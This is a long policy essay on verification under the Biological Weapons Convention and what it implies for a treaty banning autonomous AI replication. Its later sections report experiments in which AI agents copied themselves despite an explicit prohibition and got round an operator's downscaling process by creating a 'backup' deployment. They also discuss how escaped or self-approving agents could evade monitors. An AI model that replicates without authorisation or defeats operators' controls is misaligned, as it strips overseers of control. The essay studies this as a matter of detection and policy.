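Seventeen states filed returns under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987, the first year. The number rose to 52 in 1996, then fell to 35 in 2003, the lowest figure since 1990. Not until 2021 did half the members file, with 92 returns. In December 2023, BWPP (2023), a civil-society project that follows the convention, reported that the count had reached 100 for the first time that year. It rose to 113 in 2024. By 12 September 2025, the BWC Implementation Support Unit had received that year's returns from 108 of the 189 members and expected to beat the record, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*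 (2025).

Much of the recent growth comes from training. Between 2022 and August 2025 the unit ran 55 training events for 1,888 people from 145 member states, and the number of members that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. Many officials had told the unit that they lacked the legal power to make other ministries and laboratories hand over information, so failure to file often reflects weak administration rather than secrecy. Feakes warned that the gains could reverse because governments fund most of this work through voluntary contributions, which they can stop at any time.

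The totals somewhat overstate how much members disclose. A return counts even if it consists mostly of "nothing new to declare", and members encourage newcomers to start with a single form, such as the summary of their laws, and add others in later years. The share of returns made public has not grown. It was 35 to 40 per cent between 2017 and 2021, and 35 per cent of the 102 returns that had arrived by mid-August 2025, or about 36 returns. An independent researcher could therefore read that year's return for fewer than one in five members.

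Nine states filed every year from 1987 to 2021. They are Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Britain, the United States and Russia, whose record includes the Soviet Union's returns.

### Moscow's perfect attendance

The Soviet Union submitted five returns, from 1987 to 1991, while committing the largest known violation of the convention. The exchange did not cover offensive work until Form F was added at the end of that period. But governments were already supposed to report the name, location and general activities of laboratories that handled the most dangerous germs, which included the plague laboratories at Obolensk. Soviet officials were still giving visitors cover stories in January 1991, so whether or not Moscow had listed these laboratories, it had not told the other members what they were for.

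The returns did not expose the programme. Western governments learned of it from their intelligence agencies and from Pasechnik.

Russia's later returns evidently did not give a credible account of the Soviet programme either. Russia kept filing throughout the visits of 1993 and 1994, by which time the forms covered past offensive programmes, but American and British officials were still waiting for such an account in October 1994.

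Iraq filed a return in 1993, while it was still hiding its past weapons programme, and UN inspectors exposed the programme by other means.

Both cases are old and date from years when at most about 50 governments took part. A false return today would have more potential readers and would be posted on a searchable website. But there is still no one responsible for checking returns, and the forms have changed little since 1991.

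### What a return is good for

An honest return gives other governments a baseline, much as a declaration under the protocol would have. If a country lists the same four high-security laboratories for ten years and a satellite image then shows a fifth, other governments can ask why it is missing from form A. Intelligence agencies can also compare a return with scientific papers, equipment sales or the previous year's return.

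Preparing a return can also help the government that files it. An official who has to list every laboratory of a certain type may discover that the central government had no such list. CBW Events (2025), a service that reports from the convention's meetings, says that preparing the returns can help governments apply the treaty at home.

A determined violator can keep its return consistent with what outsiders can see. It can list the suspicious building and describe lawful work there, which is roughly how Biopreparat presented itself, or it can move the weapons work somewhere the forms don't cover. The exchange is therefore more likely to reveal carelessness than deceit, and it reassures governments mainly about countries they already trusted. Yearly reports from AI companies or their governments would have the same limits if nobody had the right to check them.

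In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues attribute the exchange's limited effect to low participation, doubts about whether the returns are complete and accurate, a lack of analysis, and restricted access. Of these, only participation has clearly improved.

### What governments added after 2001

The programme of yearly meetings that members adopted in 2002 led to similar programmes. In 2012 and 2013, members discussed how to get more states to file returns. Between 2018 and 2020, experts met to discuss the quality of the returns as well as their number, and governments submitted ten papers with proposals. The members could not agree on any outcome from those meetings.

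Members of the Biological Weapons Convention created its Implementation Support Unit in 2006 with three staff, and agreed in 2022 to add a fourth. The unit works within the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, organises meetings, collects the confidence-building returns and helps countries to join the convention. By comparison, the draft protocol that members gave up in 2001 provided for an organisation of about 250 people.

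Some governments have also held voluntary transparency exercises, inviting foreign experts to visit a laboratory or review how the country carries out the treaty. CBW Events reports that members have long disagreed about these exercises. Some see them as a distraction from negotiating real verification, while others see a chance to try out methods that a future system might use. Both could be right, but the exercises rely on a willing host, which was also the main weakness of the practice visits of the 1990s.

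The UN Secretary-General can also send a team to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. This power dates from the 1980s and does not come from the BWC. Its best-known use was in Syria in 2013, over chemical weapons. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) lists 649 experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories that governments had offered by July 2026. Far fewer people have trained for an investigation. Sixteen experts took the basic course in Johannesburg that month, the seventh since 2022. If the other courses were about the same size, about 112 people have taken it, or one in six of the experts on the list. As with the support unit's training, voluntary contributions fund much of the preparation.

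The mechanism covers only the use of weapons, so the Secretary-General cannot use it to investigate a state that develops and stores them without releasing them. Even after a release, the team would have to establish that the outbreak was not natural. The mechanism partly fills the gap that the protocol left in field investigations, but it does not provide for investigations of suspect facilities.

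### A new attempt at verification

In December 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification for the first time since 2001. They set up a working group, open to all members, to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, "including possible legally binding measures". Verification was one of seven topics, alongside CBMs, scientific advice, national laws, help for countries under attack, the convention's finances and the old dispute over trade and cooperation. The group got 15 working days a year and, like the protocol's negotiators, had to decide everything by consensus.

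The members hoped it would finish by the end of 2025, but that December it ran out of time and gave itself three more weeks of meetings in 2026. The annual meeting of member states that followed should have lasted three days. It ended after one because of Russian procedural objections, and none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia, according to another report by CBW Events (2025).

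#### President Trump's offer

After the group's hopeful start, but before those two disappointments, President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention "by pioneering an AI ...". The offer was vague, but its tone was markedly different from the American refusals of 2001 and 2009.

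Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about the technology. He noted that Russia had called the idea "brilliant". He wrote that no expert expected AI to close the verification gap alone, and that some now thought true verification might be impossible because biotechnology is dual-use. When he published the article in early December, he could point to no further American action.

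The United States gave few details of the plan later that month. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the blog The Trench by a writer with 29 years' experience of the convention's meetings, describes a lunchtime event that the American delegation held in Geneva on 15 December. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their CBM forms, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. When somebody asked how to establish that an AI system was fit for verification, the officials avoided the question. The United States had also not submitted a working paper on the plan to the working group.

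The Trench's criticism seems fair for what the American government had presented by then. Trump's remarks on the subject took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, and no fact sheet followed. But some of DiNanno's suggestions are sensible. Software that translated and compared 2,300 returns could do much of the reading that officials evidently do not do, and it might find a laboratory listed on one year's form but missing from the next. Checking whether a consistent set of returns was true would require information from outside the returns, and Iran has already objected to the use of open sources.

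#### The last sessions

By the working group's ninth session, in August 2026, the delegates were arguing over individual phrases in a draft report. They marked text green if they had agreed on it formally and yellow if they had agreed only in informal talks. On the first day some delegations declined to formally accept yellow passages, and the Brazilian chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, asked why they were refusing text they had already accepted informally. By the end of the week 93.5 per cent of the text was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

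That percentage overstates how close the members were to agreement. Each agreed passage holds only if they adopt the whole report, and the remaining 6.5 per cent included the hardest questions. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singled out export controls, the issue that divided rich and poor countries in the 1990s. Delegates also disagreed about which future decisions should require consensus.

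Delegations agreed on the section about confidence-building measures after Iran and the United States had both asked for more time. The section balances proposals to change the reporting forms with proposals for voluntary measures. Delegations also agreed on most of the verification section, but the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", 11 months after Trump promised to lead the effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention.

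Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told the delegates that he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, heard individual delegates wonder whether another forum would work better. He thought the obvious candidate was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. Moving to the Protocol would shift attention further towards investigating attacks and away from finding weapons programmes before anyone uses the weapons.

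The group's final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to conclude four years of work by 11 December. *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the convention still has no way to verify compliance. The annual meeting of members, from 14 to 16 December, is supposed to set the dates for the 2027 review conference, which would decide what to do with the group's recommendations.

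Success would leave the convention without inspectors. The draft report that the members debated in December 2025 proposed another working group to develop measures for verifying compliance. That group would still have to agree on the measures and on whether they should be binding. At the August 2025 session, the Swiss delegation had already concluded that CBMs would matter as much in the coming years as they do now, because nobody could tell how long a verification system would take to negotiate.

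## Can forbidden replication be told from ordinary computing?

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov (2021), an international lawyer, calls this a test of type, quantity and purpose. A laboratory may keep a dangerous strain of anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. If the treaty's members ever agree on inspections, the inspectors will have to apply this purpose-based ban.

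Whether a copy violated a ban on autonomous replication would depend on whether a human had approved it. Companies copy AI models from machine to machine all day, and a forbidden copy may differ from the others only in lacking that approval.

### Why Article I has lasted

The members have applied the definition to new technology without having to amend the treaty. In 1986 they confirmed that Article I applied to genetic engineering, according to the University of Bradford's *Lecture No 8* (2024). Twenty years later they called the convention "comprehensive in its scope" and included artificially created or altered agents, in a passage that the United Nations (2011) reprinted for a later conference. A fixed list of germs would have needed constant revision, and a violator could have picked a germ that was not on it.

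The drawback is that purpose is hard to prove. In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) regard this as the treaty's critical weakness and the reason it has no verification system. They add that a broad definition lets governments disagree about what it covers. After Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest, Denmark and the Netherlands said that the treaty did not apply to insects. Tuzmukhamedov points out that the treaty names a few "peaceful purposes" but never defines the term.

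Inspectors can at least measure type and quantity. In Iraq, their best evidence was quantity, because no hospital system could use 39 tonnes of growth medium. Neither measure helps much with AI. The model that replicates without permission is the same file a company runs for its customers. A violation can also start with one copy, while a popular model may lawfully run in thousands. So an inspector would have to rely almost entirely on the third part of the test.

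### Lawful activities that look like replication

Five ordinary activities have much in common with forbidden replication. For each, the table gives the fact that would best distinguish it from a violation and a way that fact could mislead an inspector.

| Lawful activity | What it has in common with a violation | Separating fact | How the fact can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading a model onto many servers | Weights reach new machines and start running | The operator owns or rents every machine | An intruder can rent machines through a real customer's account |
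| Automatic scaling under load | Software starts copies that no human approves one by one | A limit on how many copies can run, and where | An agent with administrator rights can raise the limit |
| Backups | A spare copy survives when the original stops | The operator can shut down both | A shutdown command reaches only the copies the operator knows about |
| Agents that start other agents | An AI system decides to start another | A human authorised the task, and the helpers stop when it ends | Helpers can outlive the task |
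| Security research on worms | A program breaks into machines and spreads | The researchers own the machines and have cut them off from other networks | A weapons programme can use the same arrangement |

An inspector could check some of these facts more easily than others. Cloud companies' billing records show who rents a machine, and configuration files contain the limits on scaling. The inspector could test whether the operator can stop the system by asking for every copy to be shut down and watching the count fall to zero, though this would not reveal a copy that was missing from the count. Human authorisation leaves no trace in the hardware, so unless somebody wrote it down, the inspector would have to rely on what the operator says.

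Automatic scaling is the lawful practice most similar to autonomous replication. Usually, a simple program adds copies of a service when demand rises and removes them when it falls. A human approved the rule and its upper limit but never sees the individual copies. This isn't autonomous replication, because the AI system has no part in the decision. But if a company puts an AI agent in charge of scaling the service that runs it, the same commands produce the same copies, and the AI system is now copying itself without a human approving each copy.

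Helper agents are more of a problem when they fail to shut down than when they start. Many run on a hosted model, so starting one moves no weights. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose agents deal with one another, warns of a "shadow population" of copies that keep running after an organisation believes it has shut them down. Each copy may have had proper authorisation at the outset, so a check made only at the moment of copying would miss the violation.

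All of this is much harder to see from outside the operator's systems. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They rate unexpected replication across infrastructure as a valuable sign that investigators have little chance of seeing in public data, but a good chance of seeing if regulators can demand private records. One interviewee warned that a sufficiently advanced system could disguise itself as normal activity. The researchers knew of no confirmed escape, so these ratings are expert judgements that nobody has tested on a real case.

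### When copying is part of the job

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory studied what agents do when they manage their own service. They used a cluster of machines run by Kubernetes, a common program that starts, stops and counts copies of other programs. They tested 21 versions of various models, ten times each, in two situations. The instructions told each agent to keep its service healthy and never mentioned copying.

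In the first situation, the researchers simulated a surge of requests that three running copies could handle. Eighteen of the 21 versions copied themselves in at least one trial, and 14 went past three copies at least once, although three of those did so in only one of ten trials. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in every trial. Qwen made 66 copies over the ten trials and went past three each time. Claude made exactly two copies per trial, which brought the total to three.

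Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. That conclusion seems too strong for this test. Adding copies is the standard remedy for an overloaded service, and the instructions did not say that three were enough. An agent that went straight to five made a guess that a cautious human administrator might also make.

In a variation on the test that is more informative about authorisation, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent that it was "not permitted to consume or interfere with any cluster resources", which on a plain reading rules out starting new copies. They tested four versions this way.

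| Version | Trials with copying, no restriction | With the restriction | With the restriction and a threat of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B, without step-by-step reasoning | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The paper's text says the Claude models complied perfectly, but its figures show that Claude Sonnet 4 kept copying itself in every trial. Zhang and colleagues also interpret the o4-mini result as a sign that threatening an agent's survival can make it less likely to follow a rule, but the number of trials with copying rose only from two to three, which is too small a change to support that. The results show more clearly that two of the four versions copied themselves in most or all trials despite the restriction. These would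 be easy cases for an inspector, because the operator's written instruction withheld permission and the cluster's log recorded the copying.

The second situation was harder to judge. The agent had orders to keep its service available, but an automatic process kept reducing the number of copies of the service to save resources. If the agent added copies, the process soon removed them. The agent could escape this by creating a separate deployment (in Kubernetes, a standing instruction to keep a given program running), which the process would leave alone. Seven of the 21 versions managed this at least once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did it most often, in seven of ten trials. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 copies over its ten trials but escaped in only two.

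*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the commands from some of these trials. One agent first told Kubernetes to run 11 copies under the existing deployment. When that failed to secure the service, it created a new deployment from the same software, with "backup" added to the name. An administrator might type either command during routine work. The two commands look different in the log, but an inspector could recognise an escape only by knowing that another part of the organisation was trying to shrink the service.

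It is also unclear whether anyone had authorised the escape. The operator had told the agent to take "appropriate measures" and had given it the rights to create deployments. The researchers counted a successful escape as completing the task. But no human approved the new copies, and the copies defeated a process that the operator had presumably set up on purpose.

These publications form one body of evidence. The laboratory first described the load test in a July 2025 edition of the report by Liu and colleagues, and the February 2026 edition repeats the results of the escape test. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. The closed models, including Claude and Gemini, copied only their agent software, which falls outside the definition of autonomous replication. All the copies stayed on the researchers' own cluster, where Kubernetes,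 not the agent, normally chooses which machine runs each copy.

Palisade Research cites apparently contrary evidence from the UK AI Security Institute, which saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests even as models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. The two findings are consistent if agents copy themselves mainly when copying helps with their task. That would ease worries about AI systems with a drive to spread, but it would make inspection harder, because most copying by agents would happen during legitimate work.

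### One forbidden copy in a million

If a monitor checks a million program start-ups, ten of them forbidden, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the lawful ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it catches all ten violations, fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. If only one start-up is forbidden, there will be at most one real alarm among about 1,000 false ones. These figures and those that follow are only illustrations.

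If an inspector needs two hours to resolve an alarm, resolving all 1,000 takes about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. If a million copies start every day, keeping up takes 250 inspectors working eight-hour days. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only one lawful copy in a million, a false-alarm rate a thousand times lower.

Combining checks can greatly reduce false alarms, at least on paper. A second check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of the lawful copies that reach it would cut the false alarms from 1,000 to ten, and a third of the same quality would leave one false alarm for every ten million lawful copies. But each check also misses some violations. If each of the three catches 90 per cent of forbidden copies, only about 73 per cent (0.9³) would be flagged by all three and reach an inspector. These figures also assume that the checks make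 unrelated mistakes. A sudden rush of customers could set off all three at once by causing unusual copying, unusual network traffic and new machine rentals.

Bollinger and colleagues report that in cybersecurity, software that flags anything unusual has a mixed record, and that human-written descriptions of known attacks have generally worked better. Such descriptions would also reduce false alarms about replication, but they would do little against a new method. It may be more productive for operators to account for lawful copies in advance, so that the search can exclude them. How easily operators could do this depends on what the treaty forbids.

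### Capability, act or authorisation

Negotiators could base the ban on what a system can do, what it does, or what a human has allowed it to do.

A ban worded in terms of capability, like the wording in the Beijing statement, would cover both Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4. Both copied themselves in every trial of the load test, so their measured ability was the same, but one made far more copies than it needed and the other never did. Palisade Research notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed replication as a capability requiring safeguards. A capability test is sensible for that purpose, because a positive result leads a company to take more care and doesn't put it in breach of the law.

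A ban could forbid any AI system from setting up a working copy of itself on another machine, or forbid this only when no human has approved it. Most hard cases would be forbidden under the first wording but allowed under the second.

| Hard case | Ban on the act | Ban on unauthorised copying |
|---|---|---|
| An agent adds two copies of itself to handle a surge of users | Forbidden | Unclear, if its operator gave only a general instruction |
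| A criminal releases an AI worm and approves all its copies in advance | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the owners of the machines must also consent |
| Researchers release a worm on their own closed network | Forbidden, unless the treaty exempts research | Allowed |
| A copy that an employee started keeps running long after everyone has forgotten it | Allowed, since no AI system made the copy | Allowed, unless approvals expire |

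Compliance with the act wording is the easiest to check, because a log can show that an agent started a copy. But this wording would also outlaw a useful way of running a computing service, and companies would press for exemptions until little remained of the ban. The authorisation wording doesn't restrict ordinary business, but its simplest form has a serious flaw. It would permit a worm that someone released deliberately, because a human would have approved its copies.

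Adding conditions can fix this. A treaty could allow an AI system to copy itself only if a named person has approved it, the owner of each machine has consented, and the approval sets a maximum number of copies, a place and an end date. The criminal's worm would then be illegal because the machines' owners had not consented. An agent with approval for three copies could handle the surge, but Qwen would have exceeded its limit in every trial. The agent that escaped would break the treaty if its approval covered only the original deployment. The treaty would cover the forgotten copy only if the end date also applied to copies that people start.

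Unlike Article I, this wording would still let a government develop a replicator as a weapon on its own machines, with an official's signature for every copy, and comply fully until it released the program. To prevent that, negotiators would have to add a clause about purpose, and inspectors would again have to determine the purpose of work that researchers may lawfully do.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests a compromise. It also defines weapons by intent, but it adds lists of chemicals and threshold quantities that determine where verification applies, according to an article from IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute. A replication treaty could likewise combine a broad prohibition with a narrower list of things to check, such as copies of models above a certain size. The list would need regular revision as small models improved. An out-of-date list would weaken the checking, but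 the prohibition would still apply to models not on the list.

### Signed approvals

Operators could digitally sign a record of each approval. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody alters the record, the signature no longer matches. Each record would identify the model, the approver, the permitted machines, the maximum number of copies and the end date. An inspector would compare the copies running on a site with the records and treat any copy without a valid record as a breach, regardless of intent.

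*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a detailed version of this idea. Rules set in advance would state whether an agent may copy itself and within what limits. Before it acted, each copy would go onto an independent register as a child of the agent that made it. It would carry a credential derived from its parent's, so cancelling the parent's credential would also cancel those of all its descendants. A software gate would block any copying that did not meet the conditions. The scheme is still a design, and its proposers accept that it would probably need further technical and legal layers.

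An automatic gate matters because hand-kept records would miss too many copies. If operators recorded 99.9 per cent of a million lawful copies, 1,000 would still lack a record, and one forbidden copy would be as hard to find among them as among the false alarms. The inspector's task would still be simpler than with false alarms, because the operator would have to explain each missing record, and a company that repeatedly failed to record copies would be in breach even if all of them were harmless.

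Bijl and colleagues propose something similar for biology. Because intent is "practically impossible to prove", they would look at how a laboratory handles dangerous agents and whether managers supervise the work, staff keep proper documents, and outsiders can examine it. Assessors would score each of the four from 1 (best) to 4, and could average the scores. A laboratory in the worst group might face an investigation, but a poor score would not be an accusation of making weapons. That gradation would suit replication records, where most faults would be clerical. Averaging is riskier, because a well-run weapons programme could have excellent paperwork. A laboratory that scored 4 for its handling of dangerous agents and 1 for everything else would average 1.75, close to the group whose work is probably peaceful.

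Signed records have the same weakness. A signature proves that somebody used a key, but not that they understood the request. Bollinger and colleagues describe military officers who approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, approving a million copies a day one at a time would take about 700 people working eight-hour days, so companies would issue general approvals covering many copies. An agent that could reach the signing key could also approve its own copies, so operators would have to keep the key on separate equipment that no agent controlled.

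When inspectors asked where its growth medium had gone, Iraq "recreated" delivery documents years after the event. An independent register that recorded the time of each entry would make this kind of forgery much harder. A government could still sign a false approval at the time, but the entry would name an official, a model and a machine, and other governments could check those details against later evidence from a defector or an intercepted message.

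So for operators who take part, inspectors could settle much of the question of intent by checking signed approvals. *Law at the Speed of AI* concedes that its register would miss a copy of an open-weight model on hardware outside the scheme. Participants could refuse to deal with such a copy, but it could still run. Inspectors can compare records with running copies only on machines they know about.

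## What would have to be declared?

Inspectors would need lists of machines before they could check signed approvals. The proposals for a ban mention registration only in general terms. The most detailed text to borrow from is a draft treaty against superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. American states and the European Union also require AI companies to report some of the information a replication treaty would need.

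### Five lists

A treaty could ask each government to declare five things.

| Declaration | Who holds the information | How others could check it | What it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and their locations | Chip makers, cloud companies and other owners | Factory, sales and customs records | The computing power of companies and armed forces |
| Data centres above a set size | Owners, electricity suppliers, planning offices | Satellite images, permits, power use | Coordinates for an attacker |
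| Models that have replicated in tests | Developers and outside testers | Another laboratory repeats the test on the same file | Which model a criminal should download |
| Authorised replication research | Companies, universities, armed forces | Publications and visits to the test network | Software flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Incidents | The agent's operator and the owner of the machine it reached | Comparing the two reports | Facts that could embarrass a company or be used to sue it |

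Private companies hold most of the information about chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, an industry research group. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. The US government could therefore compile most of a global chip register by ordering a few firms to hand over their inventories, but the Chinese government would have to decide whether to believe it.

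A declaration would need to identify the exact model file. Developers can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single number in the weights. Even slight retraining produces a new hash, so the treaty would have to cover modified versions too. The declaration should also describe the scaffold and hardware used in the test. Some entries would already be public, such as the Qwen model that copied itself in Palisade Research's experiment. Whether GLM-5.2 belonged on the list would depend on whether installing a different model counts as replication.

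The biological protocol sets a staff threshold for declaring biodefence sites. A similar threshold would miss most replication research, which a few people can do with rented machines. A better rule would require a declaration for any experiment in which a model tries to set up copies of itself on other machines, and would let researchers withhold details of the software flaws involved until someone has fixed them.

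Incident reports are the easiest declarations to check. If a copy leaves a company in one country and starts running on a server in another, both the company and the server's owner should file a report. If only the server's owner files one, the company either failed to notice the escape or kept quiet about it. The check fails if the server's owner doesn't notice the copy, which is likely when the server is neglected.

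### The draft superintelligence treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared online alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and the draft is meant to stop anyone from building it. MIRI researchers then published a revised version with a long commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

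Both versions measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would exceed the limit.

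Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction, because otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap and hide them.

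The draft sorts training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations they use.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report in advance, with the training code; inspectors may monitor the run and order a pause |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s working at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations, where the supervised range begins, and two years to reach 10²⁴, where the banned range begins. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore evade supervision quickly, but would need much longer to break the ban.

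The two versions differ in who would see the details of declared training. In the first, a new international agency would keep them to itself unless it found a violation. In the second, the agency would share information about declared runs with the United States and China, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each supervised run in writing. Companies would probably prefer the first version, but governments that distrust international agencies might accept only the second.

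A government that filed its register would also be giving its rivals a list of targets. The first draft lets states sabotage or bomb AI hardware as a last resort if they have credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that chips gathered in known places would be easier to disable. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk under the START I treaty of 1991, when they exchanged the coordinates of strategic weapons in a classified agreement.

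### Models that already exist

The draft agreement limits the making of stronger models, but autonomous replication requires only an existing one. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of them were open-weight. Scher and colleagues accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using the open-weight models. Their agreement deliberately preserves access to existing models, and they write that controlling inference as well would require more invasive measures.

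The limit on further training would not prevent replication either. The draft forbids using more than 10²³ operations to retrain an older model. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Retraining a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of hacking and installation work would therefore take about 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/600 of the reporting threshold.

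The limit on chips is also too high. Palisade Research's 27-billion-parameter replicator needed only one A100, so an owner of 16 H100s, which are faster, could run at least 16 copies without declaring anything. The register suits the largest models better, because each copy needs dozens of chips.

A replication treaty could adapt two of the draft's provisions. The draft's agency may test models produced by declared training, and it may place auditors in organisations whose work is close to forbidden research. But the tests would not cover models trained before the treaty, and the forbidden research is mainly on better algorithms and chips, so a team could teach an old model to replicate without doing any of it. The draft would also require governments to report illegal training runs they discover, but not escaped copies of a model.

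The draft would still slow replication indirectly, because the forecast that small models will soon replicate on household devices assumes that those models keep improving. Training a new 27-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens would take about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations and be illegal under the draft. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 8 × 10²³ operations and need supervision. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into algorithms, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling threefold each year. Without that restriction, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three to compensate.

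In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) said that governments could ban large training runs and leave other uses alone only while no dangerous model existed. If one did, they would have to "draw the line in a different place". In the case of replication, some open-weight models can already copy themselves in tests.

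### Balancing the chip account

A chip register is only as reliable as the check on its total. Inspectors could check that total roughly as they did for Iraq's growth medium, by subtracting the chips retired or lost from the number made and comparing the result with the number declared.

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 of them to China in breach of American export controls, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Suppose that owners had retired half a million with proper certificates and that every owner declared everything except the smuggled chips.

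| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2025 | 20,000,000 |
| Retired with certificates (assumed) | 500,000 |
| Should still exist | 19,500,000 |
| Declared | 18,840,000 |
| Missing | 660,000 |

In practice the inspectors could not be sure that anything was missing. If the sales figure were wrong by 5 per cent, or a million H100-equivalents, a real gap of 660,000 could appear as anything from 1.66 million to minus 340,000. A negative gap would mean that owners had declared more chips than were supposed to exist. An error of this size is realistic. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of about a million H100-equivalents to its estimate of who owns the world's chips, because Epoch had counted some of Oracle's twice. The correction was larger than the central estimate of all smuggling to China. For a gap of 660,000 to be twice the margin of error, inspectors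 would need to know total sales to within about 1.7 per cent.

Public estimates are much less precise than that. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central figure, although errors for different chips partly cancel out in the total. The figures also leave out smaller manufacturers and don't subtract retired chips. If owners had scrapped 2 per cent of the chips before the treaty without keeping records, 400,000 would be missing though nobody had hidden them.

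The register would also have to include chips that haven't been installed yet. Installation takes months, and Epoch AI estimates that only 12 to 16 million chips were running at the end of 2025. A government that declared only running chips would leave 4 to 8 million undeclared, and smuggled chips would be easy to hide among them.

Inspectors with legal powers could do better than outside researchers, because they could match serial numbers instead of comparing estimates. If a number were missing, they could trace the chip to its first buyer. A similar discrepancy has already been found at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. The gap of about 50,000 is a reason to ask questions but does not prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model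 allows for the possibility that none of those processors went to China.

Customs records offer another check, since the exporting and importing countries should both record each shipment. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*). Tracing individual shipments takes far more work. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips over three years. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a per cent of the gap between the two customs figures.

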